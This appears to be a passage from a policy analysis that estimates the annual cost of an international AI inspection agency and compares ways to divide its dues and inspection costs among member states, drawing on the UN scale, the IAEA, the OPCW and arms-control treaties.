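By contrast, the government is spending £165 million on another British project, a national AI biosecurity initiative, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits let the holder use a company's models without paying the normal price. They can cost the companies much less than their nominal value, because developers charge customers more than it costs to run a model. But a buyer without such a deal might have to pay closer to the nominal value, about $270 million,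 for the same use, and the initiative covers only one category of risk.

The agency's testing costs depend heavily on its terms of access to developers' models. If states required developers to provide free access for tests, the agency could spend its money on specialists and on compute for its own tools. If it paid commercial prices, it would spend more of its budget on developers' fees with each additional test.

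### Inspections, buildings and administration

In the OPCW's budget, an additional inspection seems to cost about €31,000 once the inspectorate exists. At that rate, $75 million would pay for around 2,100 inspections a year. The agency would probably need fewer, since frontier training requires large data centres and there are not thousands of those. Much of the money could go to equipment instead. Inspectors would need instruments to check what chips are doing, and nobody has yet used such instruments in a routine international inspection.

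The UK has also budgeted £40 million ($54 million) for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents get out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit serves one country, but its funding may cover several years, so the figure can't be used to confirm or rule out an estimate of $75 million a year for a worldwide inspectorate.

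Secure facilities would probably cost less than the example assumes after the first few years. The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million ($135 million) for a new laboratory. At $75 million a year, the example agency could pay that much in less than two years, and would then have the same $75 million each year for guards, maintenance and computer security. But the agency would hold unreleased models, and spending too little on protecting them could do serious damage.

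The example agency's allowance for administration looks too small. The IAEA spends about 22 percent of its operating budget on policy, management and administration. The same share of the example agency's budget would be $108 million, but the allowance is only $50 million, and part of that is for a reserve. The 600 posts presumably include accountants, translators and lawyers, which closes some of the gap. Once the buildings are ready, a planner could move money from secure facilities to administration without changing the total much.

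### How far the total could move

Staff and testing are the two largest items. Staff costs could vary greatly with pay, and testing costs with access to models. The low estimate for staff is about $75 million, assuming each of the 600 posts costs the same as one at the AI Office. The high estimate is about $265 million, assuming 216 technical employees cost $1 million each and the rest cost $130,000 each.

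The low figure for testing, $50 million, is close to what AISI might have left after paying its staff. The high figure, $300 million, is twice the original assumption, though the value of the British model credits suggests it is possible. The other three items still total $200 million.

| | Testing at $50 million | Testing at $150 million | Testing at $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff at $75 million** | $325 million | $425 million | $575 million |
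| **Staff at $150 million** | $400 million | $500 million | $650 million |
| **Staff at $265 million** | $515 million | $615 million | $765 million |

The agency would therefore cost between $325 million and $765 million a year. The top of this range is well above Curl's $500 million limit for enforcing standards, mostly because he based his estimate on organizations that don't compete with AI companies for staff.

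The lowest total is unlikely to work. Even if members approved a budget based on the AI Office's pay, the agency might struggle to fill its technical posts, as the AI Office has. The highest total also seems unlikely, since some specialists have already left AI companies for public institutes. A range of $400 million to $650 million is more realistic, and most of the uncertainty within it comes from testing.

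### Comparison with the industry

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is 1,450 times the example agency's budget of $500 million.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of this spending is for ordinary cloud services and for running existing models. Each developer's spending on compute for its most capable models remains unconfirmed. The example agency's cost would also be small relative to the revenue of at least one company. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 3 percent of Alphabet's worldwide turnover is more than €9 billion. Its turnover is therefore more than €300 billion, or $345 billion, and the agency would cost about 0.14 percent of that.

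These ratios show that the industry could afford the agency, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the agency could do its job. The US car-safety regulator crashes cars into walls to measure how a crash would affect the people inside, and it doesn't need a car factory for this. Similarly, an AI tester can examine a finished model without paying to train one. Curl thinks that a public body may never match the private sector's compute, but it doesn't have to match it to carry out inspections and tests.

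But the industry's spending can raise the agency's costs. When companies compete for researchers, the agency has to pay more for the same skills, even if its mandate hasn't changed. When companies buy more chips, the agency may have to pay more for compute or wait longer for it. Testing also becomes more expensive as models take on longer tasks. A question-and-answer test needs only a short run, while a test of whether an AI agent can break into a company's network may need a realistic copy of the network and many hours of computing for each attempt.

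A frozen budget would make this a serious problem. Suppose the same programme of tests became 20 percent more expensive every year. After five years, the $150 million programme would cost $373 million. If members had kept the total budget at $500 million, only $127 million would remain for everything else, less than the original payroll.

### Whether money is the main obstacle

Curl argues that people too easily assume an international organization would succeed if only it had more resources. Countries may be unwilling to give an AI agency authority, or may worry that it would leak sensitive information, and a larger budget would solve neither problem.

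The history of CAISI supports him. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center has also stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With ten times as much money, the center could test more models, but the public would learn nothing from the tests unless it published the results.

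Access also depends more on law than on money. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for refusing access for an evaluation. For Alphabet the maximum would be more than €9 billion, which is about 20 times the example agency's yearly budget and more than any agency could offer developers for access.

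The argument for funding an agency well is that its powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. The AI Office has had legal powers over developers that AISI lacks, but AISI started with more than twice the AI Office's funding and hired specialists faster. At least two people have moved from the AI Office to AISI. ABC News reports that even OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give more funding and support to CAISI, a public body that would test the company's models.

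Political will and money are hard to separate, because the same governments decide on both. A government that doesn't want a strong agency can refuse to give it powers, or it can grant the powers but keep the agency's budget too small for it to use them. The second choice attracts less attention, which is a good reason to agree on a minimum budget along with the mandate, even if political will is the harder problem.

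AISI's budget is a rough guide to that minimum. It tests frontier models for about $80 million to $90 million a year, with the support of a national government and without inspecting data centres abroad. An international agency with $20 million could still write standards and compare others' results, but it probably couldn't test the most capable models itself.

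## Dividing the bill among member states

Once the founders of an AI agency have a budget, they have to agree on a key for dividing the cost among members. The key is a measure such as national income, trade or air traffic. The UN's key is the obvious starting point, since its 193 members already use it and other bodies, including the OPCW and the IAEA, have adapted it.

### How the UN calculates its scale

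The UN adopts a new scale every three years. The percentages for 2025 to 2027 are in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), along with the elements of the formula. The principle is that members pay broadly according to their capacity. The calculation has six steps:

1. The UN averages each country's gross national income (GNI), which is what its residents and companies earn at home and abroad. It does this once over three years and once over six, and averages the results, so that a single unusual year doesn't change a country's share very much.
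2. It subtracts part of the external debt of countries that qualify for debt relief.
3. It gives a discount to countries whose income per person is below the world average. The discount is 80 percent of the gap, so a country at half the average gets 40 percent off. Countries above the average make up the difference.
4. It raises any share below 0.001 percent to that floor.
5. It caps the share of each least developed country (the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states) at 0.01 percent.
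6. It caps every other share at 22 percent, and the remaining members cover the excess.

The UN converts incomes into dollars at market exchange rates unless these would badly distort a country's figures. For the current scale, the committee that does the calculation used price-adjusted rates instead for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela.

### A poor state and a rich state

A simplified example shows how much the adjustments matter. Suppose the world's income after debt deductions is $100 trillion, and the average is $12,500 per person.

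The poor state has 50 million people, an income of $130 billion and an external debt of $40 billion. If the UN deducts an eighth of the debt, as if the country were repaying it over eight years, that leaves $125 billion, or $2,500 per person, which is 80 percent below the average. The discount is 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent, so the UN counts only $45 billion of the country's income.

The rich state also has 50 million people, but its income is $2.5 trillion, or $50,000 per person. It gets no discount and has to absorb part of the discounts given to poorer states. If those discounts total $8 trillion and the above-average countries have a combined income of $64 trillion, the UN adds an eighth to each above-average country's income, so it counts the rich state's income as $2.81 trillion.

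Suppose the largest economy's share is 28 percent and the ceiling cuts it to 22 percent. The other members' combined share then rises from 72 to 78 percent, so each of their shares grows by a twelfth.

| | Poor state | Rich state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 0.13% | 2.5% |
| After debt relief and discounts | 0.045% | 2.81% |
| After the 22 percent ceiling | 0.049% | 3.05% |
| Dues to the example agency | $244,000 | $15.2 million |
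| Dues per inhabitant | Half a cent | 30 cents |

If the poor state were a least developed country, it would owe only $50,000.

The discount also makes shares rise faster than incomes. If the poor state's income per person doubled to $5,000 while other countries' incomes stayed the same, its discount would shrink from 64 to 48 percent and its share would almost triple. This probably helps explain why China's share has risen so fast. It rose 4.75 percentage points in the latest scale and passed 20 percent for the first time, according to Arab News Japan's *Japan to remain 3rd largest U.N. contributor* (2024).

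### What the largest payers owe

| Member | UN share, 2025–2027 | Dues to the example agency |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $110.0 million |
| China | 20.004% | $100.0 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $34.7 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $28.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $20.0 million |
| France | 3.858% | $19.3 million |
| Italy | 2.813% | $14.1 million |
| Canada | 2.543% | $12.7 million |
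| South Korea | 2.349% | $11.7 million |
| Russia | 2.094% | $10.5 million |

These ten countries pay 72 percent of the total, and the first four pay more than half. India would owe $5.5 million, less than half of Canada's dues, although India's economy is larger. The 28 members that pay the minimum rate would owe $5,000 each.

An agency with fewer members than the UN has to adjust the UN's percentages so that they add up to 100. Since the IAEA charges the United States 25 percent, it multiplies every other rate except the lowest by about 0.962. This small correction is enough because nearly all the large economies belong to the IAEA.

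The same method can give strange results in a smaller group. WAICO's published accounts name China and 18 other founding members, half of the total. On the UN scale, China would pay 79 percent of those 19 countries' dues, and probably not much less once the other members were included. A 22 percent ceiling would make things worse, because the other 18 would have to cover 78 percent of the budget. Russia alone would owe about 31 percent, which is itself above the ceiling. A coalition without most of the world's large economies therefore has to accept one dominant payer or use a different formula.

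### Arguments over the formula

The ceiling is the most disputed element. It helps only the United States, whose diplomats have defended it under different presidents. *Statement by Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2021) called it a fundamental part of the method since 1946 and opposed any change.

The Group of 77 (2025), speaking for developing countries and China, calls the ceiling a political compromise that contradicts the principle of capacity to pay. The Assembly lowered it to 22 percent in 2000 to make it easier to settle arrears, but the group says the country that gained from the reduction has since run up most of the UN's arrears. If that account is right, lowering the country's bill did not make it pay reliably. But a ceiling also limits how much an organization can lose when one member stops paying, which may be the better reason for an AI agency to have one.

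According to CGTN's *Chinese envoy says UN membership fee should reflect countries' capacity to pay* (2024), the Chinese diplomat Dai Bing told the General Assembly's budget committee that the combined share of UN membership fees assigned to developing countries and China had nearly quadrupled in 15 years, while developed countries' share kept falling. He called this unreasonable and unfair.

The figures are correct, but they combine China with more than a hundred other countries. Uganda's delegate put the group's combined share at 30.98 percent, according to the United Nations' *Chair Calls for Fresh Ideas, Pragmatism to Tackle Many Challenges*. China alone accounts for almost two-thirds of that, and the other countries share the remaining 11 points. So the shift comes largely from China's growth, which a formula based on capacity to pay should reflect.

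The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, also wants to keep the discounts, the floor and the cap for the least developed countries, which it calls "not negotiable".

Other high payers accept the principle but want to target the relief more narrowly. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2024), a diplomat argued that the discount for low income per person does not target the countries that need it. Since the discount applies to every country below the world average and takes a percentage off income, a large middle-income economy can save far more than a small, much poorer one. She also wanted the debt adjustment to use actual debt flows, so that relief would go to countries that are making debt payments.

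South Korea has argued for keeping each country's assessment reasonably close to its share of world income, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Japan, which once paid more than 20 percent, said in the same debate that it had accepted that rate because it matched the economic realities of the time. Japan's share is now below 7 percent, so a large payer's share can eventually fall without a change in the formula. The Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations still describes assessed contributions as the backbone of the UN.

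Russia objects to the data behind the scale. When the budget committee approved the current scale in December 2024, Russia unexpectedly called for a vote and proposed an amendment about bias in the collection of economic and population statistics. The amendment failed by 67 votes to 21, with 51 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*. The UN General Assembly then adopted the scale by 157 votes to 5. The United States and China voted in favour, so the two largest payers accepted a formula that each criticizes in part.

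The best argument for copying the UN scale is that a new agency with its own income formula would have to reopen every dispute over how to calculate each state's share before it could send its first bill. In the 2024 debate, Australia's delegate conceded that the UN formula was imperfect but pointed out that 193 states had agreed to it.

The formula may still change. The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* reports that in 2025 the committee was considering other ways to set the income threshold for the discount. The committee also encouraged members to submit data on gross national disposable income, which includes transfers such as the money migrants send home and is in theory a better measure of capacity to pay. The Assembly wants recommendations by its autumn session in 2027, the year Austria hopes to negotiate the finances of its AI centre. If the centre's treaty refers to "the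 current UN scale" without a date, any changes the Assembly makes will also apply to the centre's members.

### Paying according to ships, trade and flights

Some specialized organizations also consider each member's involvement in the activity they regulate. ICAO combines capacity to pay with each country's share of air traffic. It has used the same basic method since 1959, according to its *Проект шкалы взносов на 2026, 2027 и 2028 годы* (2025).

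The effect is largest for countries with big airlines and small populations. In ICAO's draft scale for 2026 to 2028, the United Arab Emirates pays 1.95 percent, more than three times its UN share. Singapore and Türkiye pay about twice their UN shares. The United Kingdom pays a slightly smaller share than at the UN, and the United States pays 21.69 percent, nearly the same as its UN share.

ICAO also has a much higher floor of 0.06 percent. If the example agency copied it, Tuvalu would owe $300,000 instead of $5,000. That is about $30 for each of its roughly 10,000 inhabitants, compared with about 32 cents for each American. A high floor raises little money from very small countries and could easily stop them from joining.

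The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, bases its dues on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses each member's share of international trade. Curl recommends the same approach for an AI organization, because members that benefit more would pay more. In his example, a joint research body could charge by the number of researchers from each country. Italy supplies 16.1 percent of the personnel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Germany 9.3 percent, so Italy would pay more under this formula despite its smaller economy. Curl adds that the body would need to cap dues and hire on merit, or members would try to manipulate the system.

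A treaty that charges member states by compute would have to settle whether a data centre's host country or its owner's home state pays. Liberia and the Marshall Islands face a similar issue in shipping. Both pay the minimum at the UN, but they register huge merchant fleets, mostly foreign-owned, which raise their dues at the International Maritime Organization. They can cover those dues because shipowners pay to use their flags. A poor country that hosts an American company's data centre might not earn enough from it to cover its dues to an AI agency.

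Dues based on shipping or trade are also practical because governments already register ships and record trade at customs for other reasons, whereas they have no comparable register of AI chips.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lets each member choose its contribution instead of setting it by formula. A member picks a contribution class, which is a number of units, and pays that number times the unit price. The current classes and unit price are unconfirmed. Suppose the example agency set the unit price at $1 million and its members chose 500 units in total. If one member then moved from 30 units to 20, the agency would have to cut $10 million from its budget or raise the unit price for every member.

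This makes it easy for a reluctant government to join, but the budget then depends on members' generosity. The record of UN peacekeeping is discouraging: 14 countries volunteered to pay more than their required rate between 2001 and 2003, and 13 did so in the following three years, adding a full percentage point to the total. By 2021 only Bulgaria, Estonia, Portugal and Romania still volunteered, according to Kennedy.

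### The example agency under three keys

A compute key would divide the bill by each country's share of installed AI compute, much as a tonnage key divides it by share of shipping tonnage. The current shares are unconfirmed, so the following figures assume that the United States has 70 percent, China 15 percent and all other countries together 15 percent. The blend gives equal weight to the UN scale and the compute key.

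| Key | United States | China | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | $110 million | $100 million | $290 million |
| Installed AI compute | $350 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Even blend | $230 million | $87.5 million | $182.5 million |

If the actual American share of compute is ten percentage points higher or lower, the American bill changes by $50 million under the compute key and by $25 million under the blend. Under either formula, the United States would pay more than on the UN scale if it had more than 22 percent of the world's AI compute.

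Which key is fairer depends on why members should pay. The UN scale charges two equally rich countries the same amount, even if one has many more data centres and so causes far more work for the inspectors. The compute key charges the countries that cause this work. But a country without data centres also benefits if the agency prevents a disaster, and under a pure compute key it would pay nothing, even if it could easily afford to contribute.

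The compute key also makes the agency heavily dependent on the United States. If the American contribution were lost, the agency would still have 78 percent of its dues under the UN scale, but only 30 percent under the compute key, too little to pay the example agency's staff. Even under the blend, Congress would control almost half of the budget.

Trying to solve this with a ceiling of 22 percent would undo most of the compute key's effect. The American share would fall from 70 to 22 percent, and spreading the excess over the other members would push China above the ceiling too. Both countries would then pay 22 percent each and the other members together 56 percent, a split close to that of the UN scale. The blend would produce the same totals. With a ceiling this low, the compute key would still affect how the other members divided their part, but it could no longer make the country with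 the most compute pay the most.

The remaining problem is that members could underreport their compute to lower their bills. If the United States declared a tenth less compute than it had, its share would fall only from 70 to 67.7 percent, because the declared world total would shrink too, and it would save about $11 million a year. It would save half as much under the blend and nothing under the UN scale.

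No government would hide billions of dollars' worth of data centres just to save $11 million. But a government that already wanted to hide a military project would also reduce its dues slightly by doing so. If inspectors found the missing chips, it could claim that it had only counted differently to save money, perhaps by leaving out older chips or those it used mainly for weather forecasting. The agency needs complete declarations for its inspections, so it would be unwise to give members any financial reason to argue over them.

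A partial solution is to base the bill on figures from someone other than the members. A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, so the agency could use their sales records to estimate how many chips each country has bought. The records would miss resold and smuggled chips, but small errors matter less for a bill than for an inspection.

The agency would also have to update the figures often. A scale fixed for three years works fairly well for national income, which changes slowly, but a few very large data centres could change a small country's share of compute within months. The UN's contributions committee is still studying whether to recalculate even its income-based scale every year.

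The UN scale is therefore the safer basis for dividing an inspectorate's bill. If members wanted to include compute, they could give it a smaller weight. With a weight of one quarter, the United States would owe $170 million on the same assumptions, which is a large increase, but other payers would still cover two-thirds of the budget.

### Whether payment should carry votes

In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote regardless of what it pays. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, explains that budget decisions put to a vote need a two-thirds majority of those voting. The 129 members with the lowest assessments make up two-thirds of the UN and together pay 1.7 percent of the regular budget. In the example agency, they could approve a $500 million budget while contributing $8.6 million.

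The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative American think tank, argues that members that pay small shares have too little financial stake in the UN to oversee its spending properly. The worry is reasonable, but the General Assembly takes most budget decisions by consensus, which gives large payers much more influence than their single votes would. That protection may be weakening, since the EU's speaker complained in December 2024 that the Assembly's budget committee was voting on drafts more and more often.

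Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Its members bought investment shares tied to their use of the network, and their votes depended on their shares. A country that made more calls by satellite therefore paid more and had more say.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes reviving this model for a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15 percent. Forethought chose the eight because they are close American allies or essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries and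 companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together hold 67 percent of the votes, just enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement if they all agreed. The United States could block any major decision but could not pass one alone.

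Forethought concedes that this would underrepresent most of the world's population, but argues that the United States would probably not join with less influence. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The model suits a joint project better than an inspectorate, which Forethought also says is a different kind of body. Investors in an AGI project would receive a share of the profits, and votes would let them protect their investment. An inspectorate makes no profit, so a member that bought a larger share would get only more power over the inspectors. If the example agency used Forethought's percentages, the United States would pay at least $260 million a year and control the routine decisions of the agency that inspects its own data centres. China would then have little reason to let the agency's inspectors in.

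Curl suggests separating votes from dues so that developing countries have a real say, and points to CERN, where every member has one vote regardless of how much it pays. The Group of 77 defends the same principle at the UN, calling it the sovereign equality of states.

UN peacekeeping charges some members more because of the power they already have. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto its decisions, cover the discounts that other countries receive on the peacekeeping budget. Singapore's delegate, speaking for Southeast Asian countries, argued in 2024 that "permanent members should pay for these special privileges", and Japan agreed. The EU also accepts that permanent members have a special responsibility. Kennedy also wanted the ten elected members to give up their discounts, or pay a small premium, while they sit on the Council.

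If the leading AI states insisted on permanent seats on an AI agency's governing council, the treaty could similarly require them to pay a premium. They would then be paying for a known privilege, and a rich country couldn't increase its influence every year by offering more money.

Large payers will probably still want some control over the total they have to pay. The agency could give them that by requiring a double majority to approve the budget, meaning two-thirds of its members and also members that together pay two-thirds of the dues. This rule should apply only to the budget, not to inspections or their findings.

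How well a double majority works depends on the key. On the UN scale, the United States and China could block a budget together, but neither could alone. Under the blend, the United States would pay 46 percent and could block any budget by itself. Under the pure compute key, it would pay 70 percent and could also meet the financial half of the test alone. Members that charge by compute would therefore have to cap the largest payer's weight in budget votes, even if they don't cap its dues.

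## Deciding who pays for inspections

An agency can divide the cost of inspections among its members differently from the rest of its budget. A treaty can charge the inspected country, charge the country that requested the inspection, or spread the cost over all members. Arms control treaties have tried each method, and the choice also affects who can stop the inspections.

### How the IAEA shares the cost of safeguards

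The IAEA splits its dues into two parts. For 2026, members share €266.6 million of general expenses according to base rates derived from the UN scale. They share the other €172.4 million, which pays for safeguards, under a separate rule that for decades gave poorer members a discount called *shielding*.

The discount helped secure agreement on the inspections themselves. In 1970, IAEA members began drafting a model inspection agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in the talks, recalls in *Safeguards* that states that had not signed the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for its inspections, and that a number of developing countries that had joined it took the same position. In practice, the compromise held developing countries' payments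 at their 1971 level.

The IAEA's *Assessments of Members' Contributions Towards the Agency's Administrative Expenses* (1971) sets out the formula. A member qualified if its income per person was less than a third of the average for the ten richest members. It owed half its normal share of safeguards costs or 16.9 percent of its contribution to general expenses, whichever was less, but never less than its 1971 amount. The other members raised their rates in proportion to cover the gap. The resolution noted an understanding that nobody would cite the arrangement as a precedent in other organizations, but this would do little to stop AI negotiators from copying it.

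The 16.9 percent limit had no effect at first, because safeguards made up only $2.4 million of the $15.4 million in dues that the IAEA proposed for 1972. The limit would lower a shielded state's bill only once safeguards cost more than about a third of what everything else cost. But inspections grew quickly, and safeguards became the agency's largest programme in the late 1970s, according to VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023). Members later froze the shielded states' payments at their 1976 amounts.

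The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Members' Contributions for 1983* lists 74 members that qualified for relief by that year. The next year, 36 members paid 98.5 percent of a safeguards bill of about $32.4 million, according to figures in the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990). The others paid about $474,000, instead of the $3.2 million they would have owed without relief. The American share rose from 25 to 27.3 percent to help cover the difference.

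Whether a country paid its full share depended on its income, not on the size of its nuclear industry. Gabon and the Holy See were among the 36 states that paid in full, and the Holy See owed $3,537. In 1990 Cuba suggested that members consider factors such as the number of nuclear plants in a country and the days inspectors spent there when setting contributions. Belgium wanted the five recognized nuclear powers, along with Soviet Ukraine and Byelorussia, to pay for any growth in safeguards beyond inflation. These states did not have to accept inspections of their whole nuclear industries. Inspecting them fully would have cost the agency another $75 million. In Belgium's experience, an inspected country spent at least a dollar of its own for every dollar the agency spent, so these states were saving at least $75 million themselves.

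Members kept the income test in the IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions*, adopted in 1995. Shielded states would move to half their normal rates and pay nothing toward real growth in the safeguards budget. The ten largest payers could not be shielded, whatever their income per person. The IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000) then set out how to phase out the discount from 2004, over 7 years for the richest shielded members and 25 years for the least developed countries.

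Only the last group still gets a discount, paying 88 percent of its base rate in 2026. A country in this group with the minimum rate of 0.001 percent owes €1,517 towards safeguards instead of €1,724. Even if 45 countries received the discount and all had the highest share the UN allows a least developed country, it would cost other members only about €90,000 a year.

When all members share the cost, no small country can leave the inspectors short of money by refusing to pay. At the IAEA, states without reactors subsidize inspections in states that have them, but their bills are too low to discourage many from joining. The large contributors are the main obstacle to increasing the budget. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea, 2006) explains that governments have competing demands on their money and worry that a stronger agency might one day act against their interests.

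Shielding probably made this worse, since the full payers had to cover every increase. Poorer members paid almost nothing extra, but they wanted more technical assistance in return. In a 1995 IAEA record, Indonesia argues for continued discussion of funding that assistance from the regular budget too. OTA, a research office of the US Congress, found in the 1990s that members were starting to support searching for secret nuclear facilities but had not provided enough money to do it without harming other safeguards work.

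### Charging the inspected state

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them and to have their storage and destruction verified, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V has a similar rule for plants that once produced the weapons. Members share the cost of routine inspections at ordinary chemical plants.

Because the OPCW bills states for inspections of their own chemical weapons stockpiles, countries that never had such weapons don't subsidize those that did, and a state can end its inspection bills sooner by destroying its weapons faster. But the OPCW has to train inspectors and send them out before it can invoice anyone. In its early years, states with stockpiles disputed which costs belonged on the invoices, including inspectors' salaries. They also paid late, and when a destruction plant opened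 behind schedule, the OPCW had inspectors on its payroll and nobody to bill for them. Around 2001 these problems contributed to a cash shortage, and the OPCW carried out fewer inspections than it had planned. The sums involved are unconfirmed.

Another weakness is that a country may be unable to pay, as Syria said it was when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The Executive Council used its power to make an exception, and other governments funded most of the work. If a country is poor or at war, an AI agency may have to choose between waiting for payment and inspecting without it.

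In 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of eliminating its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq refused for years to sell oil on the UN's terms, so the weapons inspectors relied on frozen Iraqi assets and on money, staff and equipment from other governments. When oil sales began under the oil-for-food programme in 1996, the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and 0.8 percent of the income went to the inspectors.

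This gave the inspectors a steady income that Iraq could interrupt only by giving up its own oil revenue. It also made them less dependent on other governments. The first inspection commission had borrowed many of its experts from national governments, which led to accusations that some were spying for the United States. Its successor, which the UN set up in 1999, hired its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from the oil money.

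An AI agency could not easily copy this arrangement, because the Security Council imposed it on a defeated country. The United States and China, where most of the largest data centres are likely to be, could each veto a resolution imposing it on them.

### Splitting the cost between host and visitor

The United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors, rather than a new agency, to enforce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of their missiles. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, the host covered food, lodging and local transport on short visits, while the visiting side paid its inspectors and flew them in. Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years, but it had to pay their living costs.

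New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 short inspections a year. It appears to have divided the costs in much the same way, but the exact terms are unconfirmed. Such a split is easier to accept when both sides have the same limit on visits, because each hosts about as often as it visits. Neither side can cut the other's inspection budget. Countries outside the treaty pay nothing, but they have no inspectors of their own and must trust what the two sides tell them.

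The IAEA uses a similar division for costs that arise during an inspection. Under its model agreement, published online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the state and the agency each pay their own expenses. The agency reimburses extraordinary expenses caused by its special requests if it agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. American regulations specify when private operators can claim such reimbursement (eCFR, *§ 75.46 Expenses*).

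States that are not IAEA members have to pay the agency the full cost of their inspections. A country with a large nuclear industry can save money by joining, since the other members then share the cost.

### False alarms and sudden demands

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state if it suspects a violation there. All members normally share the cost. If the Executive Council finds that the request was an abuse, it must consider under Article IX whether the requesting state should pay some of the bill. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this rule works.

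The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has a more detailed rule. If a state's request for an inspection is frivolous or abusive, the treaty's Executive Council can make that state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Losing either right would probably deter a rich country more than having to pay.

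An AI treaty should charge states for abusive inspection requests but not for honest mistakes. From a distance, a warehouse full of ordinary servers could look like a secret training site. If the requesting state had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, poor countries would rarely risk requesting an inspection, while rich ones could request as many as they liked.

Sudden demands for more inspections raise a different problem, because regular budgets take time to change. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA had to monitor Iran's compliance. World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement* reports that Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, proposed no change to the 2016 regular budget or to members' dues. The work cost about €9 million a year. Voluntary contributions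 paid for nearly all of it at first, and the IAEA later moved part of the cost to its regular budget.

Donations let the monitoring start quickly, and they cost poorer members nothing. But any donor could have stopped paying if it turned against the deal. An AI agency could use donations to start monitoring a new agreement, and the treaty could set a date by which the regular budget would have to take over.

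### Splitting the bill for 50 data centres

Suppose an AI agreement covers 50 large data centres, and inspectors visit each one four times a year to count chips and check what they are doing. That makes 200 visits a year. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing the IAEA's 2026 safeguards budget by that number gives about $66,000 per activity. The OPCW's average is €158,000 (about $182,000) per planned inspection. At an assumed $100,000 per visit, including inspectors' pay, the 200 visits would cost $20 million a year, or 4 percent of the example agency's budget.

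The United States has 35 of the sites in this example, China has 7 and other members have 8. The second row of the table applies the IAEA's 1995 rule, and the members entitled to half-price safeguards are assumed to together account for 10 percent of the UN scale. China would not qualify for the half-price rate, because it is one of the ten largest payers. In the last row, a quarter of the cost of each visit is assumed to arise locally.

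| Rule | United States | China | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members share, on the UN scale | $4.4 million | $4.0 million | $11.6 million |
| All members share, with shielding | $4.6 million | $4.2 million | $11.1 million |
| Inspected state pays | $14.0 million | $2.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Host pays a quarter, all members share the rest | $6.8 million | $3.7 million | $9.5 million |

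If inspected states paid for their own inspections, countries without large data centres would pay nothing for these visits. But like the compute key, this arrangement would make the agency depend heavily on the United States, which could withhold the money for inspecting its own sites. Other members would save less than $9 million a year in return for this risk.

The charge could also fall heavily on a poor host. Under the UN scale, the poor state in the earlier example would pay about $10,000 a year towards inspections. If it hosted one of the 50 sites and had to pay for the inspections there, it would owe $400,000, more than its $244,000 in dues to the agency. It could pass the charge on to the data centre's owner, for whom it would be a very small expense. But a charge per site would still give owners a reason to split a large data centre into several that were too small for the treaty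 to cover.

If the United States and China made a purely bilateral agreement to inspect each other's sites and split the cost as above, China would pay $11.2 million and the United States only $5.6 million, because China would have to send inspectors to five times as many sites. The two governments could agree on equal numbers of visits, as in New START, but then China would see a much smaller share of America's data centres than the United States would see of China's.

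For an agency with many members, the UN scale is the best of these rules for dividing the cost of routine visits. Shielding poor countries from part of that cost would make little difference to the large payers, but the UN scale already gives poor countries big discounts, so a second discount would mainly be useful if they refused to join without it.

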